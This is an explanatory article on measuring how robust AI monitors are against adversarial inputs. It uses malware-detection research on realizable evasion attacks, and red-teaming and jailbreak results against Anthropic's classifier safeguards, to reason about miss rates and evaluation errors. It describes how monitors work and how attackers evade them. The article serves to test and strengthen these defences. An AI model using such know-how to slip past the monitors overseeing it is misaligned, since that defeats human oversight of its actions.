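# Realistic constraints on adversarial inputs in robustness evaluations of AI monitors

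## What does it mean to test an AI monitor against adversarial inputs?

An AI monitor is a classifier or language model that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activations and flags harmful cases. AI companies run monitors alongside their models to catch problems such as requests for help building weapons, or coding agents that act against their users' intentions. Someone who wants a harmful result has good reason to disguise it, so a monitor's accuracy on ordinary examples doesn't reliably predict how well it will work in use. In a robustness evaluation, testers therefore alter harmful examples to make them harder to detect and count how many the monitor still catches.

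That count depends on which altered inputs the testers allow and what they treat as a successful attack. Malware detection researchers faced both questions years earlier. Their attackers have to change the program itself, in what the field calls problem space, and the program must still run. They cannot directly edit the numbers that a detector computes from the program (its feature space).

### Kinds of monitor

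Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi note in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) that the dominant design puts separate guard models around the main model to screen prompts and responses. Anthropic's first system of this type, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content.

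Other monitors are language models that read a whole transcript. OpenAI runs one on its internal coding agents. It uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to review each session after it ends, including the agent's tool use and written reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring can be far more effective with access to an agent's reasoning than with its actions and outputs alone.

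An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, rather than the text itself. Probes take very little compute to run because the model has already computed the activations. The probe that Khatri and colleagues built for an 8-billion-parameter model has 12.6 million parameters and runs in under a millisecond.

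Deployed systems can combine these designs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that succeeded Anthropic's first classifiers and guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe monitors every exchange as the model writes its answer. It computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, using learned weights, and smooths it over neighbouring tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) so that one odd token does not trigger an alarm. If the result passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger text classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The older output classifier read only answers and missed some harmful ones that looked innocent without the prompt. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.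 In a month's trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of it and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Every monitor of this sort scores each item, flags those that score at or above a threshold chosen by its operators, and passes the rest. A missed detection is a harmful item that passes, and a false positive is a harmless item that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags at a given threshold.

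A lower threshold catches more harm but also stops more innocent people. Anthropic's account of the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Better training can reduce false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the system diverted about 85% fewer biology queries to a less capable model after the company rewrote the classifier's rules in more detail and retrained it.

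A miss rate means little without the false positive rate beside it, since a monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero. Before comparing classifiers on a set of recorded jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent), Cunningham and colleagues set each one's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Descriptions of the same figure can also differ. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, gives the 0.05% from the live trial as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", whereas the technical paper gives it as a rate over all queries. The two rates should be close if nearly all traffic is harmless, but some of those flags may have been correct.

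### What the attacker knows

An evasion attack changes a harmful item at test time so that a detector passes it. How easily an attacker finds such a change depends partly on their access to the detector. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines white-box access as complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. Black-box attackers lack this knowledge, but they vary in how many queries they can make and whether they see the monitor's score or only its verdict. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a monitor that is robust to white-box attacks is also robust to black-box attacks, but not necessarily the reverse. Access is only one part of a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, control over the input, feedback and resources.

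An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. Research on image classifiers, where attackers change pixels slightly to cause a wrong label, showed why such attacks are needed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine published defences whose designers had argued that they withstood white-box attack. Seven of them worked largely by spoiling the gradient, the signal that standard attacks follow to find a damaging change. Attacks built to get around this defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits that each defence's designers had set. The original tests had therefore failed to find damaging images that existed within those limits.

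### The miss rate under attack

Take *n* harmful items, such as requests that a monitor ought to flag. For each item *x*, let *A*(*x*) be the allowed set: the versions of *x* that the rules of the test let an attacker submit, including *x* unaltered. Every version in the set must keep the payload, the harmful function or content without which the attacker gains nothing. Let *s* be the monitor's score and *t* its threshold. The miss rate under attack is the share of harmful items for which some allowed version scores below the threshold:

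$$M(A)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : s(x')<t \ \text{ for some } x'\in A(x_i)\,\}$$

If the rules permit no alterations, the result is the ordinary miss rate. Khatri and colleagues tested their probe this way, on unaltered prompts and answers from three public datasets. It missed 1.5% of the harmful items in one dataset and 18.6% in each of the other two. They argue that a black-box attacker cannot easily counter a signal hidden inside the model. But such an attacker doesn't need to read the activations, only to find a prompt that produces activations the probe scores low. Khatri and colleagues left adversarial robustness to future work, so we don't yet know how hard it is to find such a prompt for this probe.

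Enlarging the allowed set never lowers any monitor's miss rate. Suppose the set *B*(*x*) contains everything in *A*(*x*) and more. Any version of an item that got past the monitor under *A* is still allowed under *B*, so every miss is still a miss, and *M*(*B*) is at least *M*(*A*). If one team allows only paraphrases and another allows any text, they can therefore publish very different miss rates for the same monitor without either having made a mistake.

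Because the definition says "for some", a harmful item counts as missed if any of the attacks gets it past the monitor. If two attacks each get half of the harmful items past a monitor, but opposite halves, their average success rate is 50%, while the miss rate under attack is 100%, because a real attacker would use whichever attack works. For this reason, Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each item before averaging across items.

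In Anthropic's test of the production version of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, two valid measures of robustness gave very different results. Paid red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They found one "high-risk vulnerability", which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that succeeds on more than five of the eight questions. That is a rate of 0.0005% per attempt, but it also means that at least six of the eight questions had a version that got through, a miss rate under attack of 75% or more on that small set. The per-attempt rate reflects how much work it takes to find such an attack (this one took 30 hours), while the miss rate reflects what someone willing to do that work can still achieve.

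### Why a test gives a lower bound

Testers cannot check every possible prompt, so they search the allowed set, by hand or with an algorithm, and record the items for which they find a version that works. If they find none for an item, they count it as robust, even if one exists. As long as every recorded success is valid, the measured rate is therefore at most the true *M*(*A*).

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define adversarial risk as the average, over examples, of the worst loss that any allowed alteration can cause. If a miss counts as a loss of 1 and a detection as 0, a monitor's adversarial risk on harmful items is its miss rate under worst-case alterations. Any particular attack gives only a lower bound on this risk, and they call the gap the model's "obscurity" to the attack. Two defences for image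 classifiers had each kept 75% accuracy under the attacks in their original evaluations, but a stronger search cut one to below 10% and the other to zero. A third defence, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples, had scored 47% and stayed close to that. The original evaluations did not show which results would hold under a stronger search.

The same thing happens with language-model monitors. Red-teamers sent 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of Anthropic's system, which used two text classifiers in sequence, without finding a universal jailbreak, a single attack that extracts detailed answers to all the target questions. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find such attacks, with substantial effort and automated tools. SC Media reported in June 2026 that about 100,000 attempts in a public bounty on Claude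 Fable 5 had also produced no universal jailbreak, though two jailbreaks worked on specific tasks. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 1 July Anthropic had added a new classifier to stop a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls.

A measured miss rate that falls when the set of allowed inputs grows is a sign of a weak search. The true miss rate cannot fall when the set grows, but the measured rate can if the search works less well in the larger set. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to check that the attack succeeds more often as they allow the attacker more inputs, and to suspect the attack when it does not.

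### Four sources of error

The quantity that matters to someone deploying a monitor is the miss rate against attacks that could really happen. Write *R*(*x*) for the versions of *x* that a real attacker could produce with the payload intact, and *m* for the rate that testers report. The error in the report then splits into two parts:

$$m-M(R)=\big(M(A)-M(R)\big)+\big(m-M(A)\big)$$

The difference between *M*(*A*) and *M*(*R*) comes from the choice of allowed set, and the difference between *m* and *M*(*A*) comes from searching and counting. Each difference can be positive or negative, so there are four possible errors.

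If the attacks allowed in a test exclude realistic ones, the monitor will look more robust than it is. The new classifier on Fable 5 blocks the technique that prompted its development "in over 99% of cases", but that figure covers only one known technique, and a blocked attacker can try another. Similarly, when Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on recorded jailbreaks, their best probe let through about 1.4% of them, but nobody had tuned those jailbreaks against that probe. The researchers then had people attack the finished system directly.

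Evaluations also underestimate the attacker's success when the search for attacks is weak or the judge rejects attacks that worked. In their comparison on recorded jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier fired at any point while the model was answering. They concede that this may underestimate the attacker's success, presumably because the user could already have received a useful part of the answer.

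An evaluation underestimates robustness when its allowed set includes inputs that no attacker could produce. Much of the research on adversarial examples assumes an attacker who edits a model's input features directly. This assumption is reasonable for pixels, but Carlini and colleagues point out that in malware detection and language modelling the features can be hard to reverse-engineer. They also argue that a classifier that fails against small, mathematically defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. Their claim is plausible for images, but it does not follow from the definitions, because if the allowed set *A* contains the realistic inputs *R* and much else, a high *M*(*A*) is compatible with any value of *M*(*R*), including zero.

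Testers also understate robustness when they count attacks that pass the monitor but give the attacker nothing useful. A prompt may pass only because its disguise has ruined the request or the answer. On a benchmark of hard science questions, one jailbreak against Anthropic's earlier classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore count a response as harmful only if it meets at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unguarded model's answer.

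A test can report the correct miss rate despite misjudging individual requests, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose that 30 of 100 harmful requests have a realistic version that evades a monitor. A test finds only 15 of these, but also counts 15 other requests whose disguised versions had lost their harmful content. The reported miss rate of 30% is correct, but a developer who retrains the monitor on the 30 recorded attacks will spend half the effort on harmless text and won't address the 15 requests the test missed.

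## What do malware researchers mean by a realizable attack?

Testers must decide which altered inputs belong in *R* before they can measure *M*(*R*), the miss rate against attacks that could really happen. In malware detection, the attacks that are easiest to compute often don't correspond to any program. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, distinguish the "adversarial features of malware" from an adversarial file. Methods borrowed from image research can produce the features, but the file is much harder to make because it must keep a valid format, still run and do the same harm. They credit Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, with the first general mathematical treatment of the difference.

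### From a program to a list of numbers

Pierazzi and colleagues write $\mathcal Z$ for the problem space and $\mathcal X$ for the feature space. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns each object *z*, such as an Android app, into a list of numbers, $x=\varphi(z)$, and the detector computes its score from *x* alone. (In the formula for the miss rate, *x* stood for the item itself. Here it stands for the numbers.)

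DREBIN, the Android malware detector they later attack, uses features that are all 0 or 1. Each records whether an app contains a particular component, such as a permission, a web address or a call to a system function. The definition of a feature mapping also covers features that nobody designed, such as the values a neural network computes internally.

Let *f* be the detector's score, positive for malicious and negative for benign. A feature-space attack adds a list of changes $\delta$ to the features and looks for the lowest score:

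$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta\,\models\,\Omega} f(x+\delta)$$

The attack succeeds if $f(x+\delta^*)<0$. The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies", and $\Omega$ is the set of constraints on feature changes. For images, $\Omega$ usually limits the overall size of the change so that the picture still looks the same. For software, it might allow an attacker to add features but never remove them, because deleting a system call could break the program. The calculation doesn't involve an actual program, so its result is a list of numbers that would get past the detector if some app had them.

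### Why the calculation does not run backwards

Finding an app with the desired features is called the inverse feature-mapping problem. Many apps share the same feature values, so those values don't identify a single app. Some combinations of values match no app. For example, an algorithm that edits features can easily produce a size of zero bytes and a call to the camera, but no working program has both.

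How much this matters depends on the mapping from inputs to features. An attacker can't turn an image classifier's internal features directly back into a picture, but the mapping is differentiable, so the attacker can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the score and edit the pixels accordingly. The mapping from code to a software detector's features is generally not differentiable. For example, an app either requests a permission or does not, so there is no gradient to follow from that feature back to the code.

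The attacker therefore has to search among real programs. Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of search. One mutates a program by trial and error, and the other uses the detector's weights to pick a promising feature change and then looks for code that makes it. In both cases, the attack counts only if the finished program scores below zero.

### Four constraints on the finished program

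Write *T* for a sequence of transformations and *T*(*z*) for the program that results. In a problem-space attack, the attacker chooses *T* instead of $\delta$:

$$\min_{T}\; f\big(\varphi(T(z))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad T(z)\models\Gamma,\qquad \Gamma=\{\mathcal T,\Upsilon,\Pi,\Lambda\}$$

The problem-space constraints $\Gamma$ have four parts.

*Available transformations* ($\mathcal T$) are the changes the attacker can make automatically. An attacker who has only the compiled version of an app may be able to add code but not safely rewrite the existing code.

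*Preserved semantics* ($\Upsilon$) means that the program still does what the attacker wants. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues treat two programs as equivalent if they agree on every test in a set $\Upsilon$. For ransomware, a test might run both versions on an isolated machine and check that they encrypt the same files. But if the only test is whether the program installs, a version that has lost its harmful function can pass.

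*Plausibility* ($\Pi$) concerns how the program looks to a person who inspects it, so testing it usually requires human judges. In one study of attacks on software that identifies a program's author, researchers surveyed developers to find out whether the altered source code looked human-written. A program full of calls whose results it never uses could get past a detector and still make an analyst suspicious.

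*Robustness to preprocessing* ($\Lambda$) means that an attack survives whatever the defender does to a file before the detector scores it. One early attack on Android detectors added entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and the permissions it wants. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a simple tool can find and remove permissions that no code uses, which would undo the attack. They therefore require that every expected preprocessing step *A* leave the altered program unchanged, or $A(T(z))=T(z)$. This is stricter than an attacker needs, because preprocessing could change the program without pushing its score back above zero.

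The requirements of Ling and colleagues (valid format, execution and harm) all concern whether the file works. Plausibility and preprocessing concern the rest of the defence, so whether they belong in $\Gamma$ depends on the deployment. If nobody looks at the files, an attacker doesn't need to make them plausible, and a tester who requires plausibility will discard attacks that would have worked.

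### Side-effect features

A hypothetical detector adds up the weights of a program's features and flags the program if the total is above 0. A malicious program scores 2.0. Its author notices that adding a link to a popular advertising service would lower the score by 1.5, and adding a settings screen would lower it by 1.0. With both, the program would score −0.5 and pass.

But a working settings screen has to save the user's choices, and the code for this calls a storage function that is common in malware. That call adds 0.8 to the score. The real program scores 2.0 − 1.5 − 1.0 + 0.8 = 0.3, and the detector flags it.

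The call to the storage function is a side-effect feature. Pierazzi and colleagues write $\eta$ for all feature changes that arise only because the program must satisfy $\Gamma$. The real program's features are then $x+\delta^*+\eta$, instead of the $x+\delta^*$ used in the feature-space attack.

Side effects can also help the attacker. If the storage function had been worth −0.3, the score would have fallen to −0.8. Side effects also vary between programs, because a program that already called the storage function would gain no new feature from the settings screen. The attacker may also be able to write the same screen another way. If a different storage function added only 0.3, the program would score −0.2 and pass. One failed attempt to build the program therefore doesn't show that the desired features can't be achieved.

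Pierazzi and colleagues compare the effect of $\Gamma$ to a projection that moves the point found by the feature-space attack to one that a working program can have. If the attack had already reached the lowest score that $\Omega$ allows, this move cannot lower the score further. If the attack stopped as soon as it crossed the boundary, the move can raise or lower the score.

### What a feature-space test proves

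Testing in feature space is cheap, so it would be useful to know what the results imply about real programs. Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about this. By the first, a feature-space attack is *necessary* for a problem-space attack:

$$\exists\,T:\ T(z)\models\Gamma,\ f(\varphi(T(z)))<0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \exists\,\delta\models\Omega:\ f(x+\delta)<0$$

If some valid program gets past the detector, then some allowed feature change does too. Subtracting the original program's features from the evading program's features gives a feature change that evades the detector. $\Omega$ must allow this change because $\Omega$ is supposed to contain every change that a valid program can produce.

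The second theorem gives a *sufficient* condition. Suppose that an evading feature change exists and that the attacker can also realize every allowed change exactly:

$$\forall\,\delta\models\Omega\ \ \exists\,T:\ T(z)\models\Gamma,\ \varphi(T(z))=x+\delta$$

If a feature-space attack exists and every feature change can be realized in an actual input, then a problem-space attack exists as well. This condition roughly holds for images, where an attacker can set each pixel independently, but it usually fails for software because changing a program to alter one feature has side effects on others. One realizable change that evades the detector would be enough for an attack to exist, but Pierazzi and colleagues require all changes to be realizable because an attacker may not know in advance which ones a real program can produce. If the condition holds only for some features, the attacker can restrict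 the search to those.

Let *M*(Ω) be the miss rate if attackers could make any feature change in Ω, and *M*(Γ) the miss rate if they must produce valid programs. The first theorem gives *M*(Γ) ≤ *M*(Ω), because allowing more changes never lowers the miss rate. The two rates are equal under the second theorem's condition.

A detector that fails a feature-space test may therefore still catch every working program. Passing the test can prove more, because if no allowed feature change gets a sample past the detector, no valid version of that program does either.

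That inference depends on a correct $\Omega$. Suppose the tester of the invented detector uses an $\Omega$ that allows only the advertising link. The lowest score is then 0.5, and the detector passes. But if the code for the link also brings in a feature worth −0.7, the real program scores −0.2 and evades the detector. The theorem still holds, because a correct $\Omega$ would have included this side effect, but the feature-space test itself would not have revealed that the tester's $\Omega$ was too narrow.

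The search must also be exhaustive. This can be easy for a detector that adds up weights. If the attacker may add any of a list of features independently, adding every listed feature with a negative weight gives the lowest possible score, so a single sum is enough to find it. Neural networks usually have no such shortcut, so a detector may pass only because the search was too weak, as happened with the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

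### The Android study

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their framework on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of which were malware. They attacked two detectors, DREBIN and Sec-SVM. DREBIN adds up a learned weight for each feature. Sec-SVM is a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. Before any attack, DREBIN detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps set aside for testing and missed about 10%, while Sec-SVM detected only 4,108 and missed 31%.

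The attacker in the study has white-box access to the detector and adds code from benign apps to malicious ones. The researchers designed the attack to satisfy all four constraints. It only adds code, and the added code never runs, so in principle the app behaves as before. The code comes from real apps, which makes it plausible, and the researchers built it to survive tools that remove redundant code. They also installed and ran the altered apps on an emulator as a basic check.

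Every app that the attack produced evaded its detector, but this 100% success rate excludes apps for which the code-editing software failed with an error. Over all the apps tried, the measured success rate was between 73.3% and 89.5%, depending on the detector and on how far below zero the attack aimed. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that the errors are bugs in a research tool and not a limit on attackers, which is reasonable as a forecast of what a determined attacker could do. Adding the code took under 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes.

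Sec-SVM did require more feature changes to evade than DREBIN, as its designers had intended. But the apps that evaded the two classifiers differed little in the general statistics that the researchers used to compare them with benign apps. Once an attacker is adding whole pieces of code, adding more features takes little extra effort. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features, as the original evaluation of Sec-SVM did, overestimates its robustness.

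### Checking that the programs still work

To test the claim that these apps keep their behaviour, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, ran the released code of Pierazzi and colleagues on 100 malicious apps. The code built four altered apps against DREBIN and none against Sec-SVM, because two parts of the software were incompatible. After they fixed this, the new apps installed but crashed on starting, so they made a second repair.

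They then applied a stricter test than installation. They ran each original app and its altered version on a real phone, with the same simulated user, and compared their calls to security-relevant system functions. The altered version passed if it ran without fatal errors and called every monitored function that the original had called.

| Attack | Installed | Ran without fatal errors | Matched the original's calls |
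|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 attack, as released | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 2019 attack, one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| 2019 attack, two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| New attack with smaller edits | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

(The paper's text gives 38 instead of 32 for the repaired attack.) An installation test would have given all four rows a perfect score. But a mismatch in the calls doesn't prove that the payload is gone. Two of the new attack's four failures happened because the monitoring software could not reconstruct the record, and an app could lose a minor function and still steal data. So the share of repaired apps useful to an attacker may be higher than 32 in 50.

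*PhantomCall* (2026) reports a similar check on Windows malware. Its attack evaded three detectors in 85–100% of cases. Of the evasive programs that the researchers ran in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), 86–97% kept their original malicious behaviour. The share of attacks that evade detection and still work is therefore somewhat lower than the evasion rate, but still high.

Scano and colleagues also measured how large side effects can be. Based on the search in the 2019 attack, apps modified to evade DREBIN should have changed in 5.0 features on average, but the finished apps differed in 20.7. Against Sec-SVM, the figures were 13.3 and 26.6. The editing software had added code that the search did not account for. Every repaired app still evaded its detector.

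Pierazzi and colleagues thought it generally infeasible to compute side effects in advance. Scano and colleagues dispute this, at least for DREBIN. Their attack lists every feature that each small edit changes, then chooses edits by their net effect. In the invented example, the settings screen would count as −0.2 (−1.0 + 0.8), and the attacker would look for a better edit. The attack evaded DREBIN by changing 1.0 feature on average and Sec-SVM by changing 6.2, the same as an attack that edits the features directly. For these two detectors, having to produce a real app hardly limited the attacker's choice of features, although a few apps failed the behaviour test.

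Their edits can also hide an app's existing components, which changes a feature from 1 to 0. An $\Omega$ that allows only additions would exclude these attacks, so a detector that passed a test under it might still be vulnerable to them.

### Realizable by construction

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, including Pierazzi, use the same four criteria for a much larger evaluation in *REPLICANT* (2026). They treat the criteria as met by construction because their attacks add code fragments taken from real benign apps. An attacker could make the change, the result should look plausible, and the malware's own code stays in place. They worked out each fragment's effect on the features in advance and scored the attacks by combining those effects, which let them run 379,680 attack evaluations.

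Like McFadden and colleagues' attack, the 2019 attack only added code from benign apps. When Scano and colleagues re-tested it, they found altered behaviour and side effects that the search had not predicted. Building and running a random sample of the apps would show whether McFadden and colleagues' fragments have the same problems.

Their attack trains on one detector and then tries to evade another, learning from the target only whether it flagged the app. Across 1,764 combinations of training detector and target, it evaded the target within 20 queries for an average of 78.8% of malware. Choosing among the same fragments at random worked for 59.4%, so having that set of fragments was enough to achieve about three quarters of the attack's success rate.

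A realizable attack success rate therefore depends partly on $\mathcal T$. McFadden and colleagues note that their rates are relative to the fragments and the dataset, and are not an upper bound on what attackers can do. In their hardening experiments, detectors trained to resist attacks that used half of the available fragments let through 8.7% of attacks that used the same half, but 91.3% once the attacker had the full set. A defender who assumes attackers have only the tested fragments could badly underestimate how often attacks will succeed.

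### Some samples may have no working evasion

The definitions do not guarantee that a realizable attack exists for every harmful program. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, makes this point formally. Let $\mathcal V(m)$ be the set of all variants of a malware sample *m* that keep its function, and let *D* be a detector that outputs 1 for malware and 0 for benign software. The successful evasions are

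$$\mathcal E(m,D)=\{m'\in\mathcal V(m): D(m')=0\}$$

If the detector flags every variant in $\mathcal V(m)$, the set of evasive variants is empty, and no algorithm can find one. Even if some variants evade the detector, an attack may need more attempts to find one than any fixed budget allows. Also requiring plausibility and robustness to preprocessing can only shrink the set.

An empty set of realizable evasions is a weak result on its own, because a detector that flags everything achieves it. In their discussion of defences, Pierazzi and colleagues describe a more interesting case, the monotonic classifier, in which adding features can never lower the score. If attackers can only add features, they can't lower a sample's score, so a flagged sample has no realizable evasion, and proving this requires no search. But on Windows malware such classifiers produced many false positives and cut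 the detection rate by 13% on average. The proof also fails if attackers can remove or hide features, as the edits of Scano and colleagues do.

Rullo also ran 11 published attacks against MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, using five malware samples from each of 57 families. The most successful attack failed to evade MalConv with 3.5% of the samples, and the least successful failed with 99%. All 11 attacks combined still failed with 1.7% of the samples, about five programs.

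Those five programs may not be truly robust, since each attack had a budget of 15 or 80 rounds, and a longer search or a twelfth attack might have succeeded. The 98.3% evasion rate also does not measure realizable evasion, because Rullo did not run the altered programs to check that they still worked. The wide gap between the individual attacks is more informative, because it shows that a tester who had used only the weakest would have found MalConv almost perfectly robust.

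Rullo did not check the programs because they were meant as training data. The paper's own method goes further and trains the detector on invented feature lists with no corresponding program. This raised detection of new samples from the target families from 510 to 558 out of 570. Unrealizable examples can apparently help train a detector, even though they are not evidence that an attacker could succeed. The false positive rate also rose, from under 1% to between 1% and 8%, so a lower detection threshold might have given some of the same improvement.

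## How do malware robustness results change when attacks must really work?

Malware researchers have mostly studied this question by hardening detectors, which means attacking a detector, adding the attacked examples to its training data with the correct label, and retraining it. This takes little work in feature space because nobody has to build a program. If detectors hardened in feature space also resisted realizable attacks, developers could mostly ignore the difference between the two kinds of attack.

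### Hardening PDF detectors

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files. A PDF consists of linked objects, such as pages, images and scripts, and most malicious PDFs carry their payload in a script. Two of the detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, examine a file's structure. Each of their features records whether the file contains a particular path through its linked objects. SL2013 uses 6,087 paths and Hidost uses 961. PDFRate examines content, using 135 features such as file size and counts of certain keywords. The researchers tested one version of PDFRate with numerical features and another with each feature reduced to 0 or 1.

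Their main realizable attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a real PDF over up to 20 rounds, keeping the most promising variants from each. It has access to the detector's score but not its internal workings. It runs the variants in a sandbox to check that they still behave maliciously.

Their feature-space attack looks for the list of features *x* that minimises

$$Q(x)=f(x)+\lambda\sum_i (x_i-x_{M,i})^2$$

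where $x_M$ holds the features of the original malicious file, *f* is the detector's score, and $\lambda$ sets a price on changes. When every feature is 0 or 1, the sum is simply the number of features changed.

Tong and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and retraining until the attack produced nothing new or they reached a fixed number of rounds. They then ran EvadeML against each hardened detector, starting from 100 malicious files kept out of training. The table gives the percentage of those files for which EvadeML failed.

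| Detector | Not hardened | Hardened in feature space | Same, with conserved features | Hardened on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (structure) | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost (structure) | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate (content, numerical) | 2% | 100% | not applicable | 96% |
| PDFRate (content, 0 or 1) | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

For the two structure-based detectors, feature-space hardening helped a great deal, but EvadeML still succeeded with 38 of the 100 files against one and 30 against the other. Hardening on EvadeML cut these numbers to 4 and 2. For the numerical version of PDFRate, feature-space hardening did better than hardening on EvadeML, but by only four files.

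In one case, the choice of features mattered even more than the hardening. Reducing PDFRate's features to 0 or 1 raised its robustness from 2% to 100% without hardening, which surprised the researchers.

Feature-space hardening also made Hidost and the numerical PDFRate noticeably worse at detecting ordinary malware when the false positive rate had to stay below about 1%. The robustness tests counted a file as evasive if it scored below zero and did not fix the false positive rate, so some of the robustness gain may come from detectors flagging more files of every kind.

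EvadeML's creators had reported that it defeated the unhardened SL2013 every time. Tong and colleagues found that a bug had made the attack software compute the wrong features, and they measured 16% robustness after fixing it.

### Conserved features

The third column of results comes from a small correction to the feature-space attack. Tong and colleagues call a feature *conserved* if changing it on its own would break the payload. One example in SL2013 is the path to a script that runs when someone opens the file, because deleting the path also deletes the script.

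The researchers wrote an algorithm to find such features automatically. It found eight among the roughly 6,000 in SL2013, seven in Hidost and four in the 0-or-1 version of PDFRate. They then ran the feature-space attack again with one added rule, where *S* is the set of conserved features:

$$x_i=x_{M,i}\quad\text{for all } i\in S$$

The attack could still change every other feature freely, including in ways no working PDF could match. Yet the rule raised robustness to EvadeML from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost, probably because the unrestricted attack can lower the score by deleting the payload's own features. Retraining on such examples teaches the detector to flag files that contain no working attack, which wastes effort and can cause false positives. The hardened SL2013 was indeed more accurate on ordinary files with the rule than without it.

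Conserved features are not the ones that best separate malicious files from harmless ones. Malicious PDFs often lack an author's name, for instance, but an attacker can easily add one. Conversely, a malicious script may need a list of pages to run, but harmless files have page lists too. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to reduce SL2013 to eight features, only three of the eight were conserved.

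Conserved features also cannot replace the other features. A version of SL2013 that used only its eight conserved features stopped EvadeML every time, but it missed 11% of ordinary malicious files at a false positive rate of 4%.

Choosing the protected features by hand gave mixed results. An expert would probably protect the features related to JavaScript, the language of most malicious PDF scripts. Protecting only these made SL2013 100% robust but left Hidost at 53%, below the 70% it reached with no protected features. A partly correct list of the features attackers must keep can therefore make a detector less robust than having no list.

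### Robustness to attacks outside the training set

Hardening on EvadeML looks excellent in the table partly because the detectors were also tested against EvadeML. Tong and colleagues then tried five other attacks, and the ranking reversed. Detectors hardened on EvadeML often failed, while those hardened in feature space with conserved features mostly stayed robust.

The largest difference was against MalGAN, which trains a neural network to choose features to add to a malicious file. Detectors hardened on EvadeML had 0% robustness to it in most cases, while those hardened in feature space with conserved features had 100% in every case. But nobody built PDFs from MalGAN's output. Tong and colleagues count the attack as realizable because it only adds features, which an attacker could do by adding objects to the file. This is plausible for structural paths, but it ignores side-effect features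 that the added objects might introduce. MalGAN is also the closest of the five attacks to the one used to train the feature-space detectors.

Results were similar for attacks that did produce real files. An improved version of Mimicry, an attack that makes a malicious PDF resemble harmless ones, mostly evaded the numerical PDFRate hardened on EvadeML but not the one hardened in feature space. A fifth attack, written for the study, exploited a flaw in how PDFRate reads keywords. It cut the robustness of the numerical version hardened on EvadeML to 30%, while the version hardened in feature space stayed at 100%.

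The keyword attack also hid the conserved features. A detector that relied only on those features fell to 0%, but one that used them just to restrict the attack during hardening still stopped 98%. The conserved features apparently helped by making the training examples more realistic, and the finished detector did not depend on them.

An attack that inserts a malicious script into a harmless PDF caused more trouble, because it could place the script on paths that SL2013 and Hidost do not record and therefore have no features for. Tong and colleagues suspect that this makes structure-based detectors inherently hard to harden.

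McFadden and colleagues saw a similar failure in detectors hardened on half of their code fragments. EvadeML covers only some of the files in *R*, so a detector's robustness to EvadeML is weak evidence about *M*(*R*) if the developers also trained the detector on it.

### Text, botnet traffic and Windows malware

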